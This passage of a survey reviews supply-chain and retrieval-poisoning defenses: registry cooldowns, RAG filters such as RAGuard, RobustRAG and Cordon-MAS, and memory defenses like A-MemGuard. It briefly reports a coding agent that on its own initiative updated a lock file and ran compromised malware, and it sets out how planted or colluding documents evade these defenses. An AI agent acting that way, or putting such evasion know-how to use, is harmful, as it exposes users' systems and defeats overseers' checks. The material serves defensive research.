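An approved list blocks anything unreviewed, such as the slopsquatted package with the valid attestation. But a list that approved packages by name alone would not have stopped the compromised versions of LiteLLM. A private mirror, which is a company's own copy of part of a registry, lets staff approve each version. But a mirror can also keep packages that the registry has deleted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major downstream mirrors of PyPI.

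GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* warns that coding agents could also bypass the mirror and fetch packages from a public index, even if the company normally uses a private one. GitGuardian also investigated a case in which an agent decided to update a project's lock file, the record of exactly which package versions to install. The update installed the compromised LiteLLM and ran its malware. The project was an experiment outside the company's monitoring, and the infection was discovered only because of an unusual load on the system.

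Human review is routine for software that comes with an operating system. Andrew Nesbitt's survey *package managers need to cool down* (2026) contrasts this with the public registries npm and PyPI, where a new release is available worldwide within seconds. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, requires a maintainer to accept each change. Debian, a version of Linux, holds uploads in an "unstable" collection for two to ten days before they move to "testing". Public registries are too large for this kind of vetting. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files that year, or over 10,000 a day.

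Even a careful reviewer can judge only what exists at the time of the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company SafeDep in which a harmless script for an agent names a package without specifying a version. Later, the author publishes a malicious version of that package, and the script installs it the next time it runs. A lock file would prevent this, because the script would keep using the version the reviewer saw.

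A frozen snapshot, such as SOSecure's copy of Stack Overflow, applies the same idea to a whole corpus. Some installers can similarly ignore every package published after a chosen date. But a snapshot keeps old mistakes and excludes new corrections. The advice to use TLSv1, for example, will stay in SOSecure's copy until someone replaces it.

### How quickly registries remove malware

Registries often act within hours of a malware report. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of these reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times don't include how long a package went unnoticed before someone reported it.

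Malware in popular packages is usually noticed quickly. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. They were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* reports that malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library, were discovered after about three hours, and the packages in an attack called s1ngularity after four. In an attack on the package telnyx, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), reports from a group of trusted researchers automatically triggered a quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

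Less popular packages can last much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

Removing a package from one place may leave it available in another. Go programs usually get their packages through a proxy, a server that keeps copies so that old programs can still be built. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) identified 2,289 malicious package versions from one campaign. At least 99.4% of those that had disappeared from GitHub were still available from the proxy. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions after the researchers reported them. A guardrail that stores copies of forum pages or security advisories has the same problem, because deleting the original has no effect until the guardrail refreshes its copy.

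### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. If someone finds malware in a release during that period, the registry can remove the release before the installer considers it.

Waiting periods spread quickly after pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added one in September 2025. Yarn, Bun, npm and Deno now have them for JavaScript, as do pip, uv and Poetry for Python, Bundler for Ruby and Hex for Elixir. Rust's Cargo offers one only in its experimental version. For Go, PHP's Composer, Dart and .NET's NuGet, the feature was still under discussion at the survey's latest update, and Nesbitt found no discussion for Maven, Gradle or Swift.

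Several tools now delay new versions by default. According to Nesbitt's survey, the code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating most extensions, and the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has had a three-day delay since August 2026, according to *package manager trends* (2026). Recent versions of pnpm wait one day, but Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, notes that this default allows a newer version when no suitable version is old enough. A newly slopsquatted package has only new versions, so the default would let it through. Setting the delay explicitly removes this exception.

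Few projects had chosen a delay before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026. The most common setting was seven days.

The evidence that waiting works comes from past attacks. William Woodruff, a security engineer, reviewed ten and found that eight had lasted less than a week. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

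These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because a list of known attacks can't include malware that nobody has found. The attacks Santos-Grueiro studied also involved existing packages with users who might notice a problem. A slopsquatted package may have no users until a model recommends it, so its first 30 days may pass without anyone examining it. GitHub says a delay does little against a dormant backdoor or a maintainer who sabotages a project, and Datadog expects some attackers to postpone the harmful behavior until the wait is over.

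Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project that had misnamed the setting and so had no delay. For components of GitHub's build service, Dependabot counts the wait from the date of the underlying code change rather than the release date. A component released yesterday from code written 100 days ago would therefore pass a seven-day wait.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

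Cal Paterson, a software developer, argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and suffer the consequences. "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first," Paterson writes. If everybody waited a week, the attack might go undiscovered for a week longer.

In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly and will examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Registry staff also have reason to look, and some users will always want the newest version.

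The PyPI attacks partly support this. Reports from trusted researchers were enough to quarantine telnyx, but PyPI also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and the incident report doesn't give the number who had installed it. Scanners can examine code before it harms anyone, so Woodruff's reply is strongest for malware with features that scanners recognize. It is weaker for harm that appears only in use, and weaker still for false forum answers, because no comparable industry checks them.

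Paterson wants the registry to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. This "upload queue" would protect people who never configured a delay and give the registry time to alert a package's maintainers, who might not know that someone had published a release in their name. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks it would be hard to introduce now that developers expect instant publication. One small Ruby registry, gem.coop, already offers a version that holds new packages for 48 hours.

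Paterson plans a stricter review queue for Soapstones, a public store of instructions that AI agents write for one another. Moderators would check each entry for attacks, and the owner of the agent that wrote it would also have to approve it. This design resembles a guardrail's guidance corpus more than a package registry does, but Paterson gives no results.

### The same delay, good and bad

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios from a maintainer's account. Suppose the maintainers of another package released a fix that same day for a flaw attackers were already exploiting. The table shows what happens to a project that waits three days before installing any release.

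| Date | Malicious axios release (real) | Urgent fix (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Someone finds the malware after about three hours, and npm removes it | The fix is available, but the project's installer ignores it |
| April 1 and 2 | The project keeps using an older, clean version | The project keeps using the version with the flaw |
| April 3 | The wait ends, and the malicious release is gone | The project can install the fix, three days late |

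A seven-day wait would not have changed the axios outcome but would have delayed the fix until April 7. The installer can't avoid this by checking the release's age, because both releases are the same age.

Dependabot and another update tool, Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates. They recognize these updates by a published advisory, so a fix without one still has to wait. The exception also relies on the advisories being genuine. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested letting a release skip the wait if it came with a CVE, a public record of a vulnerability. Another replied that anybody can issue one. The first answered that an attacker would be unlikely to want to draw attention to a tampered release, which is plausible but wouldn't prevent an attacker from trying.

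Many projects take so long to respond to security flaws that a delay of a few days adds little. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java projects that use Maven. In 445 cases where work began after a flaw became public, the median time before anyone opened an issue or proposed a change was 105 days. Only three took a day or less. A three-day wait does the most harm in projects that normally update at once, which may be the ones with the most exposed systems.

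Vetting by origin can also block fixes. Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm setting that rejects any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release. The setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand.

### Two filters named RAGuard

Automatic filters are meant to vet entries without a delay. Two unrelated question-answering systems are both named RAGuard, and neither paper tests its system on a guardrail.

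Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe the first, which screens texts after a search. It retrieves 15 texts instead of the usual five and splits each into two halves. It then measures each half's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the wording poorly. The filter discards a text in any of three cases:

- The two halves differ unusually in perplexity.
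- Either half has unusually high perplexity.
- The text is suspiciously similar to the question.

A random sample of 1,000 texts from the corpus determines what counts as unusual. The answering model then reads up to five of the remaining texts.

The main attack, PoisonedRAG, planted five texts for each of 100 questions. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase the planted texts and had people rewrite them by hand. The ranges below cover five text collections.

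| Poison | Detected | Missed (false negatives) | Clean texts flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.3–6.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 92.4–96.8% | 3.2–7.7% | 1.9–9.9% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4 | 92.3–95.7% | 4.3–7.7% | 2.6–10.0% |
| Rewritten by people | 97.7–99.2% | 0.8–2.3% | 4.0–9.4% |

The paper defines detection accuracy as the share of all texts classified correctly, but the published figures match the share of poisoned texts caught, so the table lists them as such. Paraphrasing barely helped the attacker, and the hand-written versions were the easiest to catch. On the three collections used to compare defenses, the model answered none of the targeted questions correctly without a filter and at least 97% with RAGuard.

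Those results may not hold for every kind of false entry. The filter checks for odd wording and close similarity to the question, both common in texts written to rank high in a search. It may miss fluent text like the sentences Zhang and colleagues added to Reddit pages, which got past similar filters. In a guardrail that retrieves precedents, an entry is useful because it closely resembles the case, so the third test could discard the best entries.

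Cheng and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for their system, but the proof assumes that poisoned texts are no more common in the search results than in the corpus. PoisonedRAG's texts break that assumption because they are designed to rank highly.

The second system, which Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe, starts by training the retriever to rank artificial poisoned passages below the genuine ones. After retrieval, a separate check measures how each passage affects the answer:

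1. The model answers the question using all five retrieved passages.
2. It answers five more times, leaving out a different passage each time.
3. The software gives each passage i a score, A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH_i).
4. It removes the passage with the highest score, and the model gives its final answer.

Here s_i is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when passage i is removed. A passage scores highly if removing it changes the answer or makes the model more certain.

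The test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection. Kumar and colleagues report attack success as a percentage of the questions for which the search found a poisoned passage. The table converts those percentages into numbers of questions.

| Poisoned share | Questions where poison surfaced | Successes, ordinary retriever | Successes, trained retriever | Successes with the check, either retriever |
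|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 | Not tested |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 | Not tested |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

Training the retriever lowered attack success only at the 10% level, from 10.1% to 7.2%. At the other three levels, attack success was slightly higher with the trained retriever, even though it found the correct passage more often. The check after retrieval stopped every attack in the tests that used it. Those tests were small, and even zero successful attacks in 190 questions would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1.6%.

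Kumar and colleagues exclude six kinds of attack:

- manipulation of opinions on questions with no single correct answer
- instructions hidden in documents
- floods of irrelevant documents that crowd out useful ones
- backdoors that respond to a trigger
- malicious user queries
- attacks optimized with access to the model's or retriever's internal workings

They have not tested the system against PoisonedRAG either. They also acknowledge that the check can miss poisoned passages when several make the same false claim, because removing one leaves the others to support that claim.

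The check can also remove a genuine passage that contains a unique and decisive fact. With the check at the 30% level, the trained retriever found the correct passage for 27.4% of questions, down from 31.8%. This would be a serious problem for a guardrail whose verdict depends on a single rule, because removing that rule would change the answer most.

### False alarms in a mostly clean corpus

A filter with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose that a corpus has 100,000 entries, of which 10 are poisoned, and that a filter detects 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Scanning the whole corpus would give:

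- poisoned entries flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- clean entries flagged: 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

Only about one flagged entry in 530 is poisoned. Checking them all would take about 83 hours at one minute each. Deleting them without checking would remove a twentieth of the clean corpus, perhaps including the only entry on some unusual subject. Catching more of the poisoned entries would hardly help, because even a filter that caught all ten poisoned entries would flag the same 5,000 clean ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for about half the flagged entries to be poisoned.

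The first RAGuard avoids much of this work by screening only the 15 texts retrieved for each question. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would discard fewer than one clean text per question on average, and others could usually take its place. With no attack, the model still answered at least 99.8% of the test questions correctly. But a guardrail's corpus may not have a substitute for a discarded rule.

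Filters for malicious packages have reached the much lower false-positive rates needed to scan a whole registry. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 PyPI packages and flagged 144. Human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, so the other 31, about 0.05% of the clean packages, were false alarms. A 5% false-positive rate would have produced more than 3,200 false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) scanned 91,949 packages over 37 days with a filter set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day. These counts don't show how many malicious packages the filters missed.

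A filter setting too sensitive for a registry may suit a single company. The second study also monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company, with the filter set to a 10% false-positive rate. Because there were so few packages, staff had only 1.24 false alarms a day to review.

Text filters are unlikely to match these rates soon. Malicious packages usually contain code that downloads a program or collects passwords, and software can look for that code. A false statement in a forum answer may have no such feature.

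## When does consulting a second source help?

A false forum answer may look ordinary enough to pass a filter but still contradict the package's documentation or a security advisory. A guardrail can use such conflicts by requiring several sources to agree before it acts, which is called redundancy. This protects the guardrail only if one source can be wrong without the others being wrong too. The experiments below tested question-answering systems and AI agents' memories, not guardrails.

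### How much independence adds

Suppose a guardrail asks five sources whether a package is safe and follows the majority. Each source is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

P = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four sources out of five, respectively. The majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The benefit of using a majority shrinks quickly when some sources copy from the same place.

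| How the five sources are related | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| All five are independent | 0.9% |
| Two repeat one origin, and the other three are independent | 2.8% |
| Three repeat one origin | 10% |
| All five repeat one origin | 10% |

In a majority vote among five sources, three copies of the same source are as bad as five because three votes decide the result. Copies can also look like wide support, as when the package name react-codeshift spread from a single change to 237 repositories. AI models share errors too. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, so asking another of them would have confirmed the mistake.

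The voting rule also matters. Suppose a guardrail consults two independent sources, an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each, and the guardrail allows an action only if both approve. To get a harmful action allowed, the attacker must corrupt both sources, which happens 1% of the time. Corrupting either one is enough to block a harmless action, and that happens 19% of the time. With three sources and a majority rule, each attack succeeds 2.8% of the time.

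These percentages apply when sources are corrupted at random, but attackers choose their targets. An attacker who can write to three of the five sources will win every vote, however reliable those sources normally are. Defenses against poisoning therefore usually set a limit on how many entries the attacker controls.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary retrieval system puts all the passages it finds into one prompt, so a single planted passage can change how the model treats the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defense called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart:

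1. The system retrieves passages, normally ten, and shows each one to the model separately.
2. The model answers the question from that passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. For short answers, it collects the keywords that enough answers share, then asks the model to answer from those keywords without seeing the passages.

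For longer texts, the system instead adds up the probabilities that the separate passages give to each possible next word. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, which limits the influence of any planted passage.

Suppose an attacker can plant k′ passages. These passages push out up to k′ of the lowest-ranked genuine ones, and the rest still vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes among the remaining genuine passages, the result is guaranteed to hold whatever the attacker writes. For example, a guardrail might retrieve ten precedents, two of them planted. If the eight genuine ones vote six to two for blocking, the attacker can only narrow the result to six to four. If they vote five to three, the attacker can force a tie.

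Xiang and colleagues tested the system mainly with one planted passage in ten. The table gives their results for Llama 2 (7B). "Guaranteed" means that the answer stays correct whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

| Task | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
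| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 53–56% | 31–36% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2–70.6 | 38.8–46.4 |

A guardrail that chooses between "allow" and "block" is closest to the multiple-choice case, where the guarantee is strongest and Llama 2 lost only one percentage point of accuracy. Across both models in the main test, accuracy on questions fell by at most 7 percentage points, while scores for biographies fell by up to 15 points. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guarantee weakened with more planted passages and disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.

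The guaranteed figures are minimums. In simulated attacks, the attack success rate was at most 15% against RobustRAG, but reached 97% against ordinary retrieval on one set of questions. Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and the unpoisoned passages, so researchers can use it to rate a defense, but it can't certify a live verdict. An operator who uses a plain vote can at least see the margin and send close results to a person.

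Reading each passage separately works poorly for some policies. If one passage states a rule and another states its exception, a model that sees only one may reach the wrong verdict. RobustRAG has the same difficulty with questions that require facts from several documents, and Xiang and colleagues leave those questions to later work.

### How many entries can an attacker place?

PoisonedRAG's success depended heavily on how many texts the attacker planted, rising until there were enough to fill the results. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five by default. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time with Google's PaLM 2.

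Retrieving more passages helped only partly. When the system retrieved 50, the five planted texts made up about a tenth of the results, but the attack still succeeded on 41–43% of questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. The model read all the passages together and did not take a majority vote among them, so outnumbering the planted texts was not enough to stop the attack. Many of the other 45 passages may also have contained nothing about the answer.

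The attack also worked when a model had to judge whether the retrieved texts supported or refuted a claim, and it produced the verdict the attacker wanted in 88–97% of cases.

Later attacks needed only one planted text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested whether adding correct passages would counteract the poisoned ones. On HotpotQA, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 83% to 1%, but the success rate of the paper's own single-text attack, CorruptRAG, fell only from 97–98% to 74%. A single planted text can therefore override correct ones if the model reads them all in one prompt.

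In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a single-document attack that succeeded on 61–91% of questions, depending on the model and question set. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document per question, succeeded on 22–46%. A limit on how many entries one person can add would therefore weaken some attacks much more than others.

The ToxicRAG test favored the attacker. For the 100 questions from Natural Questions, the searchable collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so most questions had about one relevant passage to counter the false one. The attack had its lowest success rate, 61–63%, on the largest collection, which held 9,139 genuine passages from MS-MARCO. The search retrieved a planted document for only 66% of those questions, so the attack probably succeeded nearly every time that happened. If so, the rate was lower because the search often missed the planted document,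 not because genuine passages outweighed it. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, each result came from one run, and Lu and colleagues tested no defenses.

### Is the outlier false, or the crowd?

RobustRAG's successors still depend on the attacker's documents being outnumbered, or on some other information about which sources are reliable. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) takes the second approach, using search rank or known reliability to choose which documents to trust, and proves guarantees for the result. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. Reliability scores could help a guardrail that already knows its sources, such as one that consults both an official policy and a forum, but not if an attacker can earn a high score.

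*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups from the retrieved texts and combines what the model extracts from each group. In its standard test, one of the eight retrieved texts is poisoned (20%, rounded down). *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents that stand out in a second model's internal representations. It reports low attack success on three question sets, even when attackers knew the defense, but its guarantee assumes that most of the documents are honest.

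*GuardRAG* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It groups documents by meaning and removes clusters that look coordinated. This can catch an attacker who plants many similar texts, but the pattern may be too weak to detect if only a few are retrieved. Genuine documents that agree closely can also look coordinated. A guardrail's corpus may contain many such documents, since several advisories about one flaw should agree.

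A single entry that disagrees with the rest could have been planted by an attacker, or it could be the only one that is up to date. Several entries that agree could reflect a real consensus or be copies made by one person. The operator often can't tell which from the text alone, so these defenses work best when the operator has some reason to expect a particular kind of attack.

### Letting disagreement decide the outcome

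A model that finds a contradiction won't necessarily act on it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions among retrieved documents and ignore suspicious claims. Attack success fell only from 34% to 24%. In some cases, the model noted a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

Cordon-MAS therefore prevents the component that writes the answer from reading the documents. It divides the work among four components:

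1. The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, each with its source.
2. The auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects those that matter a great deal but have little support.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes an answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

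R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

I(c) measures how much the answer changes when claim c is removed. S(c) is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it even if it is true. If half the other claims agree, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes. An unsupported claim with an influence of 0.6 also passes, so single-source evidence fails only when the answer depends heavily on it.

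Across five question sets, attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time without a defense, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. But Cordon-MAS also declined 40% of questions when there was no attack, ranging from 21% on MS-MARCO to 60% on HotpotQA, where the auditor can't connect facts from separate documents.

Many of the questions Cordon-MAS declined would have been answered wrongly. The undefended system answered every question and got about 53% right. Cordon-MAS got about 49% right and 11% wrong, and declined the other 40%. That may be a good tradeoff for a question-answering system. A guardrail that declined at the same rate would block about 400 of every 1,000 harmless actions or refer them to a person, and people might soon approve the referrals without reading them.

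The 2.1% figure is also uncertain because each set had only 50 questions. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, attack success was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

The defense failed most often when an attacker planted several documents that supported one another. The auditor let through 70.3% of these attacks, and 63.3% got past every component. Yu and colleagues accept that comparing the retrieved documents with one another cannot distinguish collusion from real agreement if the attacker wrote all of them. When the auditor also used what the model had learned in training to judge whether a claim was plausible, the success rate of colluding documents on SciFact fell from 46.9% to 26.5%. That knowledge served as a second source the attacker had not written to, but it would be less useful for a package or vulnerability that appeared after training ended.

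### When copies become the majority

A-MemGuard uses consensus to filter an agent's memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that the model works out what each retrieved memory would lead it to do, and the defense removes memories whose reasoning differs from the rest. The defense also stores a lesson about each failure to guide later decisions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists its reported mitigation rate as more than 95% of attacks.

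A-MemGuard did much less well when Li and colleagues compared it with SAFE-Mem, which limits each memory's influence based on its source. On their main set of attacks, it lowered the attack success rate from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6-terra, but only from 49.8% to 41.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Some of these attacks repeated the same false claim in several paraphrased copies.

| Model and number of copies | Attack success, no defense | With A-MemGuard | With SAFE-Mem |
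|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, three copies | 45.1% | 36.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five copies | 76.5% | 68.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, three copies | 28.2% | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, five copies | 36.7% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success from 36.0% to 68.1% to the copies becoming the consensus. The table is weak evidence for this. The three-copy and five-copy attacks used different sets of cases (344 and 226), and success rose by about the same amount with no defense. With GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard did slightly better against five copies than against three. The memory also returned only four facts at a time, so three copies could already form a majority and five could fill all four places. A cleaner test would vary the number of copies of the same claim, starting with one.

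*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) also supports this explanation. It reports that A-MemGuard copes with a few planted entries but fails when an attack floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other. Both this paper and the SAFE-Mem paper propose defenses that compete with A-MemGuard, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, the failure is expected under majority voting, because a rule that removes the minority removes the true entries once false ones outnumber them.

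Checking memories for consensus can also discard good ones when there is no attack. On ordinary questions about long conversations, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 19.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5, though it made almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini. People often mention a fact only once in a conversation, so there may be no other memory to corroborate a true one.

### When there is only one source

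New and obscure topics leave a consensus rule with little to compare. RobustRAG's rule for short answers illustrates the problem. It keeps a keyword if the number of answers containing it is at least

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten do, a keyword must appear in at least two answers. If five or fewer do, one is enough, and a planted passage can put its own keyword before the model. Without this lower threshold, the system would often discard everything it had found. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person can't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful, honest ones outnumber the malicious ones.

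A consensus check needs at least two entries to compare. When there is only one, the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned agent memories, skips the check and doesn't count the memory as safe. A guardrail needs a similar rule, because a report of "no disagreement found" after reading one entry may look like confirmation.

Many of the decisions in earlier sections are of this kind. The registry entry, README and repository of a newly slopsquatted package may all come from one stranger, and an empty result from the vulnerability database does not count as a second source. A search for more pages may find only copies of the README, and each copy would raise a simple count of sources.

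A guardrail could instead count all entries from the same account, publisher or imported feed as one vote. Provenance records make this possible for signed packages. On a forum, an attacker can open several accounts, so separate usernames are weak evidence of separate people.

A different kind of check may help more than consulting another page. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a fixed rule and the models each caught problems the other missed, because the rule looked up versions in a database and the models took into account where advice came from. For a new package, inspecting the code in isolation would give evidence that doesn't depend on the author's description.

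If no such check is available, the guardrail can wait or ask a person. But an obscure package may go unexamined during the wait, and the person asked may have only the same README to consult.
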